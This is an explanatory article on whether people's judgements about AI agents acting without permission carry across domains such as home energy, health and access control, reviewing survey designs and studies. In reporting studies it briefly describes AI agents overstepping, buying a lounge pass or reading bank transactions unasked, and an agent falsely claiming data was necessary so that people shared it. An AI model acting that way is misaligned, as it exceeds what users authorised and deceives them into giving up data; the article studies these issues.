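# Whether human preferences about AI agent behaviour transfer across application domains

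## What does it mean for a preference about an AI agent to transfer?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. For example, an agent can log in and cancel a subscription rather than just explain how to do it. When researchers ask the public what agents should be allowed to do, they often ask about a single domain, which is an area of application such as home energy or health support. Each domain has its own tasks, stakes and affected people. A preference transfers when a judgement people make in one domain also holds in another.

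A preference about an agent's behaviour may not transfer from one domain to another. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user, Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked her on a cheaper flight, flagged a subscription she forgot to cancel and proposed a dinner. She approves all four with a tap, but hesitates when the same agent offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust the timing of her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay with her manager. The only difference is the part of her life in which the agent would be acting.

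Definitions of an agent vary in how much independence they require. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, reserves the term for software in which a language model tracks its state across interactions, makes multi-step plans, uses external tools and services, and can act without a human approving each step. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition, in which agents pursue goals across multiple domains with limited external control, so working across domains is part of being an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, treats autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and describes a level at which the agent may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves.

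### An agent that acts without asking

An agent that goes beyond that level acts without being asked. In a home energy system, it reschedules the washing machine to 3 a.m., when electricity is cheap. On social media, it posts a birthday greeting in the user's name. In health support, it notices that the user has missed several doses of a medicine and alerts her sister. In access control, which covers who may enter a building or open a file, it lets a courier into the lobby or opens a personnel file for a colleague. In every case, the agent could instead send a message and wait for approval.

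To find out what people think of this, a researcher writes each case as a scenario (often called a vignette), a short description of a situation and an agent's action. People then rate the action, for instance from 1 for "completely unacceptable" to 7 for "completely acceptable". The rating measures acceptability, meaning how permissible people judge the action to be. An action's level of acceptance in a domain is the average rating it receives there.

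In all four cases the agent lacks permission, but the cases have little else in common. A bad laundry schedule leaves the user with a damp shirt, and she can change it the next day. She can delete the greeting, but some people will have read it. Her sister cannot unlearn the news about the medicine. In access control, it is not obvious whose permission counts, since the message may go to an office manager while the file belongs to an employee who knows nothing about it. "Asking first", which a designer might list as one option in a settings menu, may therefore be several different behaviours.

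### Why one agent meets all four cases

Whether preferences transfer matters because a general-purpose agent works in many domains, and its makers may not have asked the people affected in each one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) explains that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while the system's configuration determines how far it acts without direction. ChatGPT, for example, can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a suitable tool. A user can therefore connect an agent to a calendar, then a thermostat, then a door lock without changing the setting that governs when it stops to ask.

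Such a setting is usually a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as starting points that users and developers can override, the "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. At scale, defaults let people anticipate what a model will do without writing their own instructions each time. In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a coding agent that may read the files in a project without asking but needs approval before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. This default is reasonable in programming, where reading files is mostly harmless and the damage comes from changes, but in health support, reading the diary may already be intrusive. Anthropic adds that the right balance between autonomy and oversight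 "varies dramatically across scenarios".

A default also depends on an assumption about what the user wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, told them to interpret ambiguous instructions by assuming that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants. It also required an agent and its user to share a "scope of autonomy", covering the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI conceded that its defaults would not suit every user and context. Applying the assumption about the average person well requires knowing what that person wants in a given domain, and for many domains nobody has asked people what they want.

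OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company puts more weight on judgement and says models should understand human intentions and values well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that the duty to control side effects had changed from a rule that users could not override to a default that they can. He also noted new guidance to use what is known about a user without overgeneralising from it. Together, these two changes illustrate the problem of transfer, because a user who waives the duty for her laundry has not obviously waived it for a call to her sister.

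A default trained in one domain can spread to others without anyone deciding that it should. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its general-access models, that training a model to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on it. They give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person might develop a general habit of protecting itself from blame, including in conversations unrelated to emotions.

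### Four things that can transfer

Whether preferences transfer has no single answer, because a set of ratings contains several things, and some can transfer when others don't. Suppose a researcher collected ratings for the four cases and got the following imaginary averages.

| | Home energy | Social media | Health support | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts unasked | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
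| Agent asks first | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The level of acceptance does not transfer here. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people on average accept the unasked change to the laundry and reject the unasked call to a relative. A developer who had only the energy figures and assumed that the rating of 5 applied everywhere would overestimate acceptance in health support by three points and release an agent whose behaviour people there find clearly unacceptable.

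The order of options does transfer. In all four domains people rate asking first above acting unasked, so a developer who knew only the order in home energy would choose the better of the two options everywhere. But the developer couldn't tell from the order whether the better option is good enough. If asking first scored 3 in health support instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the sensible conclusion might be that the agent should leave the sister out of it. The order also depends on which options the researcher listed. A third option, acting and then reporting at once, might come top in home energy, where few people want to approve a wash cycle, and fall well below asking first in health support. The order of the original two options would then transfer, but the order of all three would not.

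A weight is how much one consideration, such as risk or honesty, moves a judgement. The table contains one consideration, permission, and its weight is the gap between the two rows: 1 point in home energy, 2 on social media and in access control, 3 in health support. In symbols,

rating = *b* + *w* × *x*

where *x* is 1 if the agent asks first and 0 if it does not, *b* is the rating for acting unasked, and *w* is the weight of permission. Home energy has *b* = 5 and *w* = 1, and health support has *b* = 2 and *w* = 3. For the order to transfer, *w* only has to stay above zero. For the weight to transfer, *w* has to stay the same number. The levels transfer only if *b* stays the same as well. In this table, then, the order survives while the weight of permission triples.

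Weights can also stay the same across domains while levels differ. If the ratings for asking first were 6, 4, 3 and 5, permission would be worth one point in every domain, but the levels would still be far apart. This can happen when domains differ in how much of some consideration they contain. Suppose people start from 6 and take off a point for each step in how personal a matter is, with the laundry counting as one step, the door as two, the greeting as three and the missed medicine as four. They would then rate the laundry 5, the door 4, the greeting 3 and the medicine 2, which are the table's ratings for acting unasked. On this reading, people apply the same rule in every domain, and the levels differ because some matters are more personal than others.

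A stable weight of that kind would be more useful to a designer than any single level, because it would give a forecast for a domain nobody has surveyed. The designer could judge how personal the new matter is, count the steps, and subtract the weight for each one. But four averages cannot show whether people share a common rule, because the same numbers would also come from people with separate worries about embarrassment online, burglary at the door and family quarrels over health.

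### One person compared with another

Averages also hide differences between individuals. A person's standing, meaning how high or low their ratings are relative to other people's, can transfer even when all the group's averages shift. Here are two ways the ratings for the agent that acts unasked might have come out if the survey had only two respondents, Ruth and Omar.

| | Home energy | Social media | Health support | Access control |
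|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady standing: Ruth | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Steady standing: Omar | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shifting standing: Ruth | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shifting standing: Omar | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Both versions average 5, 3, 2 and 4, as before. With steady standing, Ruth is two points more permissive than Omar in every domain. An agent that had learned this from their energy settings could reasonably guess that she would also be more permissive than Omar about the front door. It could not conclude that she would welcome the call to her sister. She is more permissive than Omar about the call, but her rating of 3 is below the midpoint, so she is still against it.

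If people's standing shifts between domains, their energy settings are a misleading guide to their other preferences. Ruth is more permissive about laundry and health, Omar about posts and doors, and a profile of either of them as "someone who likes autonomous agents" would be wrong half the time. The averages don't show this. To see it, a researcher needs the same people to judge several domains, as in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, where every respondent judged one scenario in each of nine domains. The level of acceptance can also transfer perfectly while standing flips, as it would if Ruth and Omar gave ratings of 6 and 4 in one domain and 4 and 6 in another.

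### Preferring, accepting and being right

So far "preference" has covered both what people want for themselves and what they think should be allowed, and the two need separating. Omar may not want an agent that moves his washing to the small hours, because the noise wakes him, but have no objection to other households using one. He would rate it low if asked "would you want this?" and high if asked "should this be allowed?". For a budget energy tariff, the codebook of *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) has one label for the view that the tariff should be allowed and another for the view that it is "not for self".

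Conversely, Ruth might be glad to have her own sister alerted but oppose alerting relatives by default for all patients, since some patients have relatives who should not be told.

What people want for themselves may transfer across domains while what they accept for others does not, or the reverse. A comparison that mixes the two will find differences between domains that actually come from asking different questions. This mistake is easy to make because scenarios can put the reader in different roles. Scenarios about home energy tend to invite people to think as the owner of the washing machine. In a scenario about access control, the reader may be a visitor at the door or an employee whose record is on file, judging an agent that works for somebody else.

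No rating settles whether the agent's action is right. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, makes this point about risky technologies, using nuclear waste repositories shared between countries as his test case. He argues that studies of social acceptance cannot capture everything that matters morally about such a technology, while ethical analyses typically leave out stakeholders' opinions, so good governance needs both. His "ethical acceptability" is close to what "right" means here, whereas the acceptability that a survey measures is what people judge permissible. To combine studies of acceptance with ethical analysis, he proposes wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which one adjusts judgements about cases, moral principles and background theories until they fit together.

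People's acceptance of an agent's action can transfer across domains without showing that the action is right. In access control, for example, suppose the staff of a company all give an acceptability rating of 6 to an agent opening job applicants' files unasked, and give similar ratings to unasked actions in every other domain. Acceptance has then transferred about as well as it could. But the applicants, whose files these are, took no part in the survey, and a moral objection on their behalf is as strong as it was before the survey. A low rating doesn't show that an action is wrong, either. People may dislike the thought of an agent calling a relative unasked and still be mistaken to rule it out for a patient who has collapsed and cannot answer the agent's message.

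## How are preferences elicited with scenarios, and do the answers predict what people do?

A researcher who wants to know whether a preference transfers has to decide what each scenario describes and who sees which one. These decisions limit what the answers can show. Take this access-control scenario:

> You work in an office building. At 6 p.m. a courier arrives with a parcel for a colleague who has gone home. The AI agent that runs the doors checks the courier's delivery number and gives him a pass to the lobby without asking anyone.

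In the simplest study, a few hundred people rate the agent's action in a story. If the researcher adds a matching story for each of the other domains, she can compare how acceptable people find the action in each one. If every story has a second version in which the agent asks first, she can also compare which of the two options people rate higher in each domain.

You can't tell from single ratings why two stories score differently. If the courier story gets a 4 and the laundry story a 5, the reason could be the stranger, the hour, the shared building or any other difference between the stories. This limit applies to *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 US adults. In one of its stories, an agent at home suggests a break to someone overwhelmed with work. In another, an agent in a hospital monitors a patient's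 emotional state and alerts the care team to distress. The stories differ in place, stakes and the agent's job, so Mathur and colleagues compared whole stories and did not try to separate the effects of the three.

### Changing one feature at a time

A factorial survey keeps the story and varies its features. Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022), in *Vignette Analysis*, trace the method to work by Rossi in 1979, which brought the experimenter's practice of varying several factors at once into the sample survey. The courier story could vary like this:

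| Feature | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The pass opens the lobby | The pass opens the room with the staff's medical records |
| Reversibility | Security can cancel the pass at any time | Nobody can cancel the pass before morning |
| Urgency | The courier can come back tomorrow | The parcel goes back to the sender unless the courier gets in within five minutes |
| Who supplies the agent | The owner of the building | The courier's employer |

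Each row should change only one thing. Putting insulin in the parcel, for example, makes the delivery urgent but also raises the stakes, so a higher rating could come from either change.

Four features with two versions each make 16 stories. Each respondent rates several of them, drawn at random. To measure how much reversibility matters, the researcher compares the average rating of the eight stories in which security can cancel the pass with the average of the eight in which nobody can. If the averages are 4.6 and 3.4, being able to cancel raises the average rating by 1.2 points. The other three features balance out because each version of them appears equally often in both groups.

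Using only five stories, the original and one with each row's change, would take less work but would miss the effects of combinations. People might forgive an uncancellable pass to the lobby but object strongly to one to the medical records, and only a design that combines both changes would show this. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues warn that designs which leave out some combinations can mix up the effect of a feature with the effect of a combination. They also recommend analysing the ratings with multilevel models, which account for ratings from one person being more alike than ratings from different people.

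To test whether a weight transfers, the researcher varies the same features in every domain and compares the results, but it is hard to make the changes equally large. In home energy, an irreversible action might be a wash cycle that the user cannot stop. If irreversibility lowers the score by 0.3 points there and 1.2 points at the office door, people may care less about reversibility at home, or a wash that cannot be stopped may have smaller consequences than a pass that cannot be cancelled.

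The length of the scenarios can also distort the comparison. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three political science survey experiments with more and less detailed scenarios. Telling people that a scenario was hypothetical made no substantive difference. Added detail weakened the measured effects, which they attribute to respondents remembering the changed feature less well. So a researcher who needs five sentences to explain access control and only one to explain a washing machine might find smaller weights in access control even if people care equally about both.

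### Choosing between two agents

In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly pick one of two options whose attributes vary. For example, agent A might come from a courier's employer and give the courier a pass that security can cancel, while agent B comes from the building's owner and gives the courier a pass that security can't cancel. Someone who picks A has put reversibility above who supplies the agent, at least in this pair. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much of one attribute people will give up for another.

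The usual analysis goes back to work by McFadden in 1974. Each option has a value, *V*, which is the sum of the weights of its attributes. The probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

where exp(*V*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *V*. If the two agents are identical, their values are equal and the probability is 50%. Suppose that security can now cancel A's pass, that this attribute is worth 0.5, and that the agents are otherwise the same. Setting V_B to 0 and V_A to 0.5 gives exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 and exp(0) = 1. The chance that someone chooses A is then 1.65 / 2.65, or about 62%.

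The same weight changes the percentage less when people already lean strongly towards one option. If A starts with a lead of 2 from its other attributes, its chance of being chosen is 88%, and the extra 0.5 raises it only to 92%. Reversibility could therefore have the same weight in two domains but add 12 percentage points in one and 4 in the other. A researcher testing for transfer should compare the weights rather than the percentages.

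In this formula, adding the same number to both values leaves the probability unchanged, so a forced choice can't show whether people like both agents or object to both. It can test how people rank the options and how much weight they give each consideration, but not how acceptable they find the options, unless the researcher adds a "neither" option or a separate rating.

Careless answers also shrink all the weights, because respondents who pick at random pull every probability towards 50%. If people pay less attention to questions about laundry than to questions about medicine, every weight in home energy will come out too small. It is safer to compare ratios of weights, such as whether reversibility counts for twice as much as urgency in both domains.

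Conjoint analysis, a closely related method from marketing research, often presents the options as a table of attributes. People may rate or accept each option instead of choosing between them.

### Many one-sentence scenarios

The designs so far examine a few stories closely. *Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024) instead proposes a survey of many "micro scenarios", each a short text or even a single word. People rate every scenario on the same three to five questions, such as how risky a technology is, how useful it is and what they think of it overall. Brauner suggests 16 to 24 topics per survey, or a random subset for each person if there are more. He recommends about 100 ratings per topic, which in his experience gives a margin of error of about a quarter of a scale point.

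The answers form a grid with a row for each person and a column for each topic. Each column's average is that topic's level of acceptance, and each row's average is that person's general leaning. A row average can hide the differences that matter for standing, though. In the imaginary example where Ruth's and Omar's standing shifted between domains, both averaged 3.5, so they would look equally permissive even though they disagreed by two points in every domain. To study standing, the researcher has to keep the ratings for each domain separate.

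Micro scenarios can also suggest how much weight people give to different factors. In a survey of medical technologies, Brauner and Offermann found that perceived benefits explained most of the differences in overall ratings, and perceived risks much less. But their survey did not vary benefit while holding everything else constant, as a factorial survey would. For example, technologies that people find beneficial may also be more familiar to them, so familiarity could account for some of the apparent weight of benefit.

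When a scenario is short, people may fill in different details. Reading "an agent lets a courier into a building", one person may picture an office at noon and another a block of flats at night. Brauner accepts that this probably makes the answers more varied. He also recommends choosing topics systematically, by combining underlying features, because a list chosen by intuition may over-represent some kinds of case.

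He warns that the method does not suit technologies with fundamentally different purposes, which is a harder problem for research across domains. His example is virtual reality for entertainment and MRI scanners in hospitals, about which people have different values and expectations. The purposes of an agent that schedules laundry and one that watches over a patient differ nearly as much. A study of agents can reduce the problem by asking about the same act in each domain, such as proceeding without approval, but people will still judge the act partly by what the agent is for.

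### The same people or different people

The table below shows what each design can test when the researcher repeats it in several domains.

| Design | Level of acceptance | Order of options | Weight | One person's standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-scenario ratings | Yes, for the stories used | If each story has several options | No | If the same people rate every domain |
| Factorial survey | Yes, averaged over versions | Yes | Yes | If the same people rate every domain |
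| Discrete choice with a forced choice | No | Yes | Yes | Only in their weights, with many choices per person |
| Micro scenarios | Yes | If the list includes the options | Only as a correlation | If the same people rate several topics in every domain |

Only standing always requires the same people to judge several domains. Levels, orders and weights can still be compared when different people judge each domain, as long as they are randomly assigned. But each group then rates its cases without seeing the others. Someone who reads only about laundry may give her least favourite laundry story a 2, but might have given it a 5 if she had first read about medical records.

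Having the same people judge every domain avoids this, and a personal habit of giving high ratings affects all domains alike. But people tire, and they compare the stories with each other. A respondent who has just read about medical records may rate a story about laundry higher than she otherwise would, which exaggerates the difference between the domains. Shuffling the order spreads these effects across the stories but does not remove them.

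In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each of the 289 respondents saw every domain but only nine of the 45 scenarios, so about 58 people judged each scenario. Two respondents' answers could differ within a domain because they had read different scenarios. Mathur and colleagues had all 200 people rate all 12 of their scenarios, which makes individuals easier to compare, but those scenarios cover only homes and hospitals.

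### Survey answers and Swiss votes

All these designs record what people say about imaginary cases. To check whether the answers match what people do, researchers need a real decision that closely resembles the survey. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted by secret ballot.

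In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with survey answers. In 2014 they asked 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities to judge invented applicants. The descriptions covered seven attributes, closely matching those on the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of five formats. The formats described applicants either in a paragraph (a "vignette") or in a table (a "conjoint"), and showed either one or two at a time. In four formats respondents could accept or reject each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose one of two.

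The researchers then estimated how much each attribute changed the chance of rejection, once from the votes and once from each survey format. This gave 21 effects to compare. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Format | Average gap | Largest gap | Effects that differed significantly, out of 21 | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 4 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 4 | 63% |
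| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 | Not possible |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 9 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 7 | 70% |

The paired conjoint matched the real votes best. In those votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and the paired conjoint reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single vignette, which looks most like the leaflets, showed no statistically detectable effect of origin.

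Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that attention explains the ranking, although they did not design the study to prove it. With single vignettes, 72% of respondents accepted everyone, which means they gave no weight to any attribute. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task. For research on AI agents, this counts against the simplest design, in which people rate one short story after another.

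A good format does not make up for unsuitable respondents. When the researchers gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the largest gap rose to 28 points, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared.

Even the best format, the paired conjoint, underestimated the rejection rate, predicting that about 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected when 37% were. In this case, the relative weights of the attributes carried over from the survey to the vote, but the rejection rate did not. A developer could therefore place some trust in such a survey to learn what matters to people, but should be more careful about using it to predict whether enough people will accept an agent.

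This evidence is only indirect for AI agents. The voters were judging people, on a subject long debated in Swiss politics, and attitudes to immigration stayed fairly stable between the votes and the survey. Many people have never used an agent, and their views may change once they have. The leaflets also gave voters a fixed set of facts that could be reproduced in the survey, whereas someone deciding whether to trust an agent knows things that no scenario mentions, such as its recent mistakes. The study covered only one kind of decision, so it cannot show whether surveys predict behaviour equally well in different domains.

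### A hiring survey that failed the same test

A later study matched its survey even more closely to the real situation, but the survey predicted behaviour much less well. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points when employers responded to the applications, but made no difference in the survey.

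Hidden prejudice among employers does not seem to fully explain the mismatch, because the survey also failed to predict the effect of an uncontroversial attribute, dropping out of higher education. Applicants who had dropped out did slightly better than other school leavers in the real applications, by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points, but five points worse in the survey. Leaving out respondents who tended to give socially desirable answers, or who rushed, did not bring the results closer together.

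By contrast, the average level was similar, with employers inviting 54% of the real applicants and 59% of those in the survey, though the mix of applicants differed slightly. This is the reverse of the Swiss result, so surveys may not always get weights right and levels wrong.

Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, report that comparisons of survey answers with behaviour have produced highly varied findings, and propose an explanation based on norms and costs. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* draws on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that intentions predict actions less well when people have little control or face high personal risk. If the same is true of AI agents, people's answers about laundry should predict their behaviour better than their answers about medicine do. A researcher who compared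 actual use in the two domains could then wrongly conclude that a preference does not transfer, when in fact the survey was less accurate about medicine.

Forster and Neugebauer still recommend factorial surveys for their original purpose, which was to study attitudes and judgements about norms. Whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable is a judgement about norms. A person can think an agent should not read private messages, and then let her own agent do it, without changing her mind about what is permissible. The hiring result is therefore a stronger argument against using scenarios to predict what people will do than against using them to learn what people think agents should be allowed to do.

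### The limits people state and the permissions they grant

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) points out that research on delegating tasks to AI has relied heavily on stated preferences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with behaviour. Its participants were 113 US residents who did not work in software. They first answered eight short scenarios, choosing whether an assistant should take that kind of action automatically, only after asking, or never. They then supervised an assistant through a simulated day of travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

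One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the actions that an AI model referred to them. In both groups, the outcome matched people's earlier answers about 75% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. In 56 cases, someone in this group had answered "never" to the matching scenario but set the rule for that kind of action to "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

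That is 43%, but it probably overstates how often people go back on a "never". The 56 exclude participants who turned their "never" into a rule, because the system blocked the action without asking them. The scenario also described an optional purchase "you didn't ask for", while the later request said only "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". Some participants may have failed to notice that they had not asked for it, rather than changed their minds. The study also involved no real money or data, and people may be stricter when those are at stake.

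Yan's results also show that it is hard to apply one answer to a whole category. Each of the 35 people who wrote rules had judged two scenarios in each of the four categories, and the two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs. For example, someone might let the assistant pay a small fee to finish a task but not let it buy an extra on its own initiative. The same people chose "ask" in 114 of the 140 rules they wrote.

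*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, shows that the agent can influence the answer. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports that 203 US adults in the study imagined training a personal assistant in 2049 and decided which data it could share with which apps. They could allow or refuse the sharing permanently, or do so once and be asked again next time. The same person might share her location with one app but not another. But when the agent wrongly presented data as necessary for a task, people shared it 78.2% of the time. People may therefore give more approval when a scenario describes an agent as "needing" a medical record than when it only describes the agent opening the record.

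The permissions people grant in use can be a poor record of their preferences, so developers may not be able to rely on them in place of surveys. In a small usability study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115 more, Salerno, Gao and colleagues advise in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue.

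When a survey answer and a click conflict, either could be misleading. A better test would observe a decision that takes more thought than dismissing a request that interrupts other work, such as whether to hand a task to an agent. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an interface that lets users carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, and records which they do. The operations range from reading information, which carries little risk, to deleting it, which is hard to undo. A study could ask people about matching scenarios and then observe them using such an interface in several domains. This could show whether the gap between answers and actions is the same in each domain.

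### Supporting an agent without wanting one

Surveys and actual use may differ partly because surveys ask what people accept rather than what they want for themselves. To measure this difference, Mathur and colleagues asked respondents, for each scenario, whether they would actively seek out the service for themselves, whether they would actively avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. The 12 scenarios combined four situations with three types of agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated robot.

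In all 12, people supported the agent for others more than they wanted it for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap averaged 0.20 and ranged from 0.14 to 0.23. The ranking of the four situations was much more consistent than the scores themselves. An agent that reports an elderly parent's fall scored highest on all three questions, and one that suggests a break from work scored lowest.

Mathur and colleagues asked separately about avoidance because people can have no use for an agent without objecting to it. For example, someone may not need a fall alarm because her parents are in good health. The wording also makes respondents more likely to support an agent for others than to want it themselves, since it is easy to be glad that a service exists for people who are assumed to want it. Respondents had to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human. People who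 doubt this in real life may be less supportive than the survey suggests, both for themselves and for others.

The gap also varied with how respondents rated their own knowledge of AI. In the quarter who rated it lowest, willingness to seek out the agents averaged 0.45 and support for others 0.69, a gap of 0.24. In the top quarter, the averages were 0.72 and 0.89, a gap of 0.17.

A gap of 0.20 would be 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. A study could find a gap that large between two domains merely because it asked about personal use in the first and availability to other people in the second.

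## How much does acceptance of AI agents differ from one domain to another?

Wheeler and colleagues asked the same questions about all nine of their domains. They asked respondents how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely, on a scale from "none" (0) through "a moderate amount" (2) to "the entire amount" (4). They also asked how much respondents would pay for an automated version of the task as a one-time service.

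| Domain | Average desired automation (0 to 4) | Median one-time price |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

The averages for travel and mental health are 0.89 points apart, a little over a fifth of the scale. Mental health accounts for much of that gap, since the other eight averages are within half a point of each other. People answered "none" in 31.8% of cases for mental health, compared with 10.4% for travel and 9.7% for learning.

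Answers vary much more within each domain than the averages vary between domains. Even in mental health, about two-thirds of respondents wanted the AI to do at least some of the task, and 10.0% wanted it to do everything. For travel, 10.4% wanted no help. Personal finance had the second-highest share of "none" (18.7%) but also the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%), so its middling average partly hides a split among respondents.

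Differences between domains account for only about 4% of the variation in the 2,601 answers, according to a rough estimate from the published figures. The variance of the answers, meaning their average squared distance from the overall mean, is about 1.67. It would be about 0.07 if everyone had given exactly their domain's average. The rest of the variation comes from differences between people, between scenarios within a domain, and from chance.

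The domain thus predicts poorly what one person wants, but it still matters to a developer with many users. Of a thousand users like these respondents, about 104 would want no help with travel, and about 318 would want none with mental health.

The ranking of domains also depends on what people are asked. They wanted the most automation in travel, but would pay a median of $5 for it, the same as for mental health. They would pay the most for help at work, where they wanted less automation than average. Concern about privacy was highest in mental health and personal finance and lowest in learning and creative work, although creative work came second to last for desired automation.

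### Who makes the final decision?

Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable descriptions, 66.2% involved help or collaboration, 48.0% had the AI carry out the task itself, and 25.6% involved both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work but the person keeps control of the important decisions.

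Only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI does. The share of people who want this is probably higher, because the question did not mention approval, and someone who asks for "help" with a booking may assume they will confirm it themselves. But the survey does not show that most people want the final say, or that they want it equally in every domain. It also has no descriptions from people who answered "none", who made up almost a third of respondents in mental health.

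The kind of help people described varied by task. In 91.9% of descriptions of support with emotional distress, people asked for help or collaboration. In 76.8% of descriptions of scheduling appointments, they asked the AI to carry out the task.

The main question does not distinguish an agent that asks first from one that acts without asking. Someone who wants an agent to do "a lot" of the work of booking a holiday may still want to approve the payment. The averages therefore measure how much work people would hand over, and are only indirect evidence of which actions they find acceptable.

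### What the nine averages leave open

Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI before. Of these, 88.2% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and more than half used language models daily. People with less experience might want less automation everywhere, which would leave the gaps between domains unchanged, or they might be more cautious only about health and money, which would widen them.

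Each average also depends on which five tasks represent the domain. The household tasks include finding recipes and checking for gas leaks, and the workplace tasks include sorting receipts and reviewing job applicants. The survey has too few answers per scenario to compare individual tasks reliably.

The choice of tasks may matter most in mental health. One of the five tasks is journaling, which the survey describes as writing about one's thoughts and feelings to process them. Journaling would lose much of its purpose if an AI did the writing, so some people may have answered "none" without objecting to AI in mental health generally. They might have welcomed an agent that found them a therapist.

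The order of the questions may also have affected the results. The published survey outline lists the domains in a fixed order, with mental health immediately after physical health, so thinking about diagnoses and medicines may have influenced people's answers about mental health. Tiredness alone would not explain the ranking, because travel and communication both scored high, although travel was third in the survey and communication was eighth. Wheeler and colleagues measured how much acceptance differs between domains, but they did not test whether considerations such as trust and privacy influence people more in some domains than in others.

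### Two settings with the same average

The table gives more detail on two domains, homes and hospitals, from the survey by Mathur and colleagues. It shows how willing people were to seek out each agent for themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent's job | Chatbot | Autonomous robot | Remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home: reports an elderly parent's fall | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Hospital: gives directions to someone confused | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
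| Hospital: alerts staff to a patient's distress | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Home: suggests a break from work | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The home scenarios average 0.58 and the hospital scenarios 0.56. The two settings are also almost level on whether people would avoid the agent and whether they would be glad it existed for others. However, the two home agents rank first and last, 0.19 apart on average, so the similar averages for the two settings are not enough to conclude that domain makes no difference or that one set of defaults would suit both.

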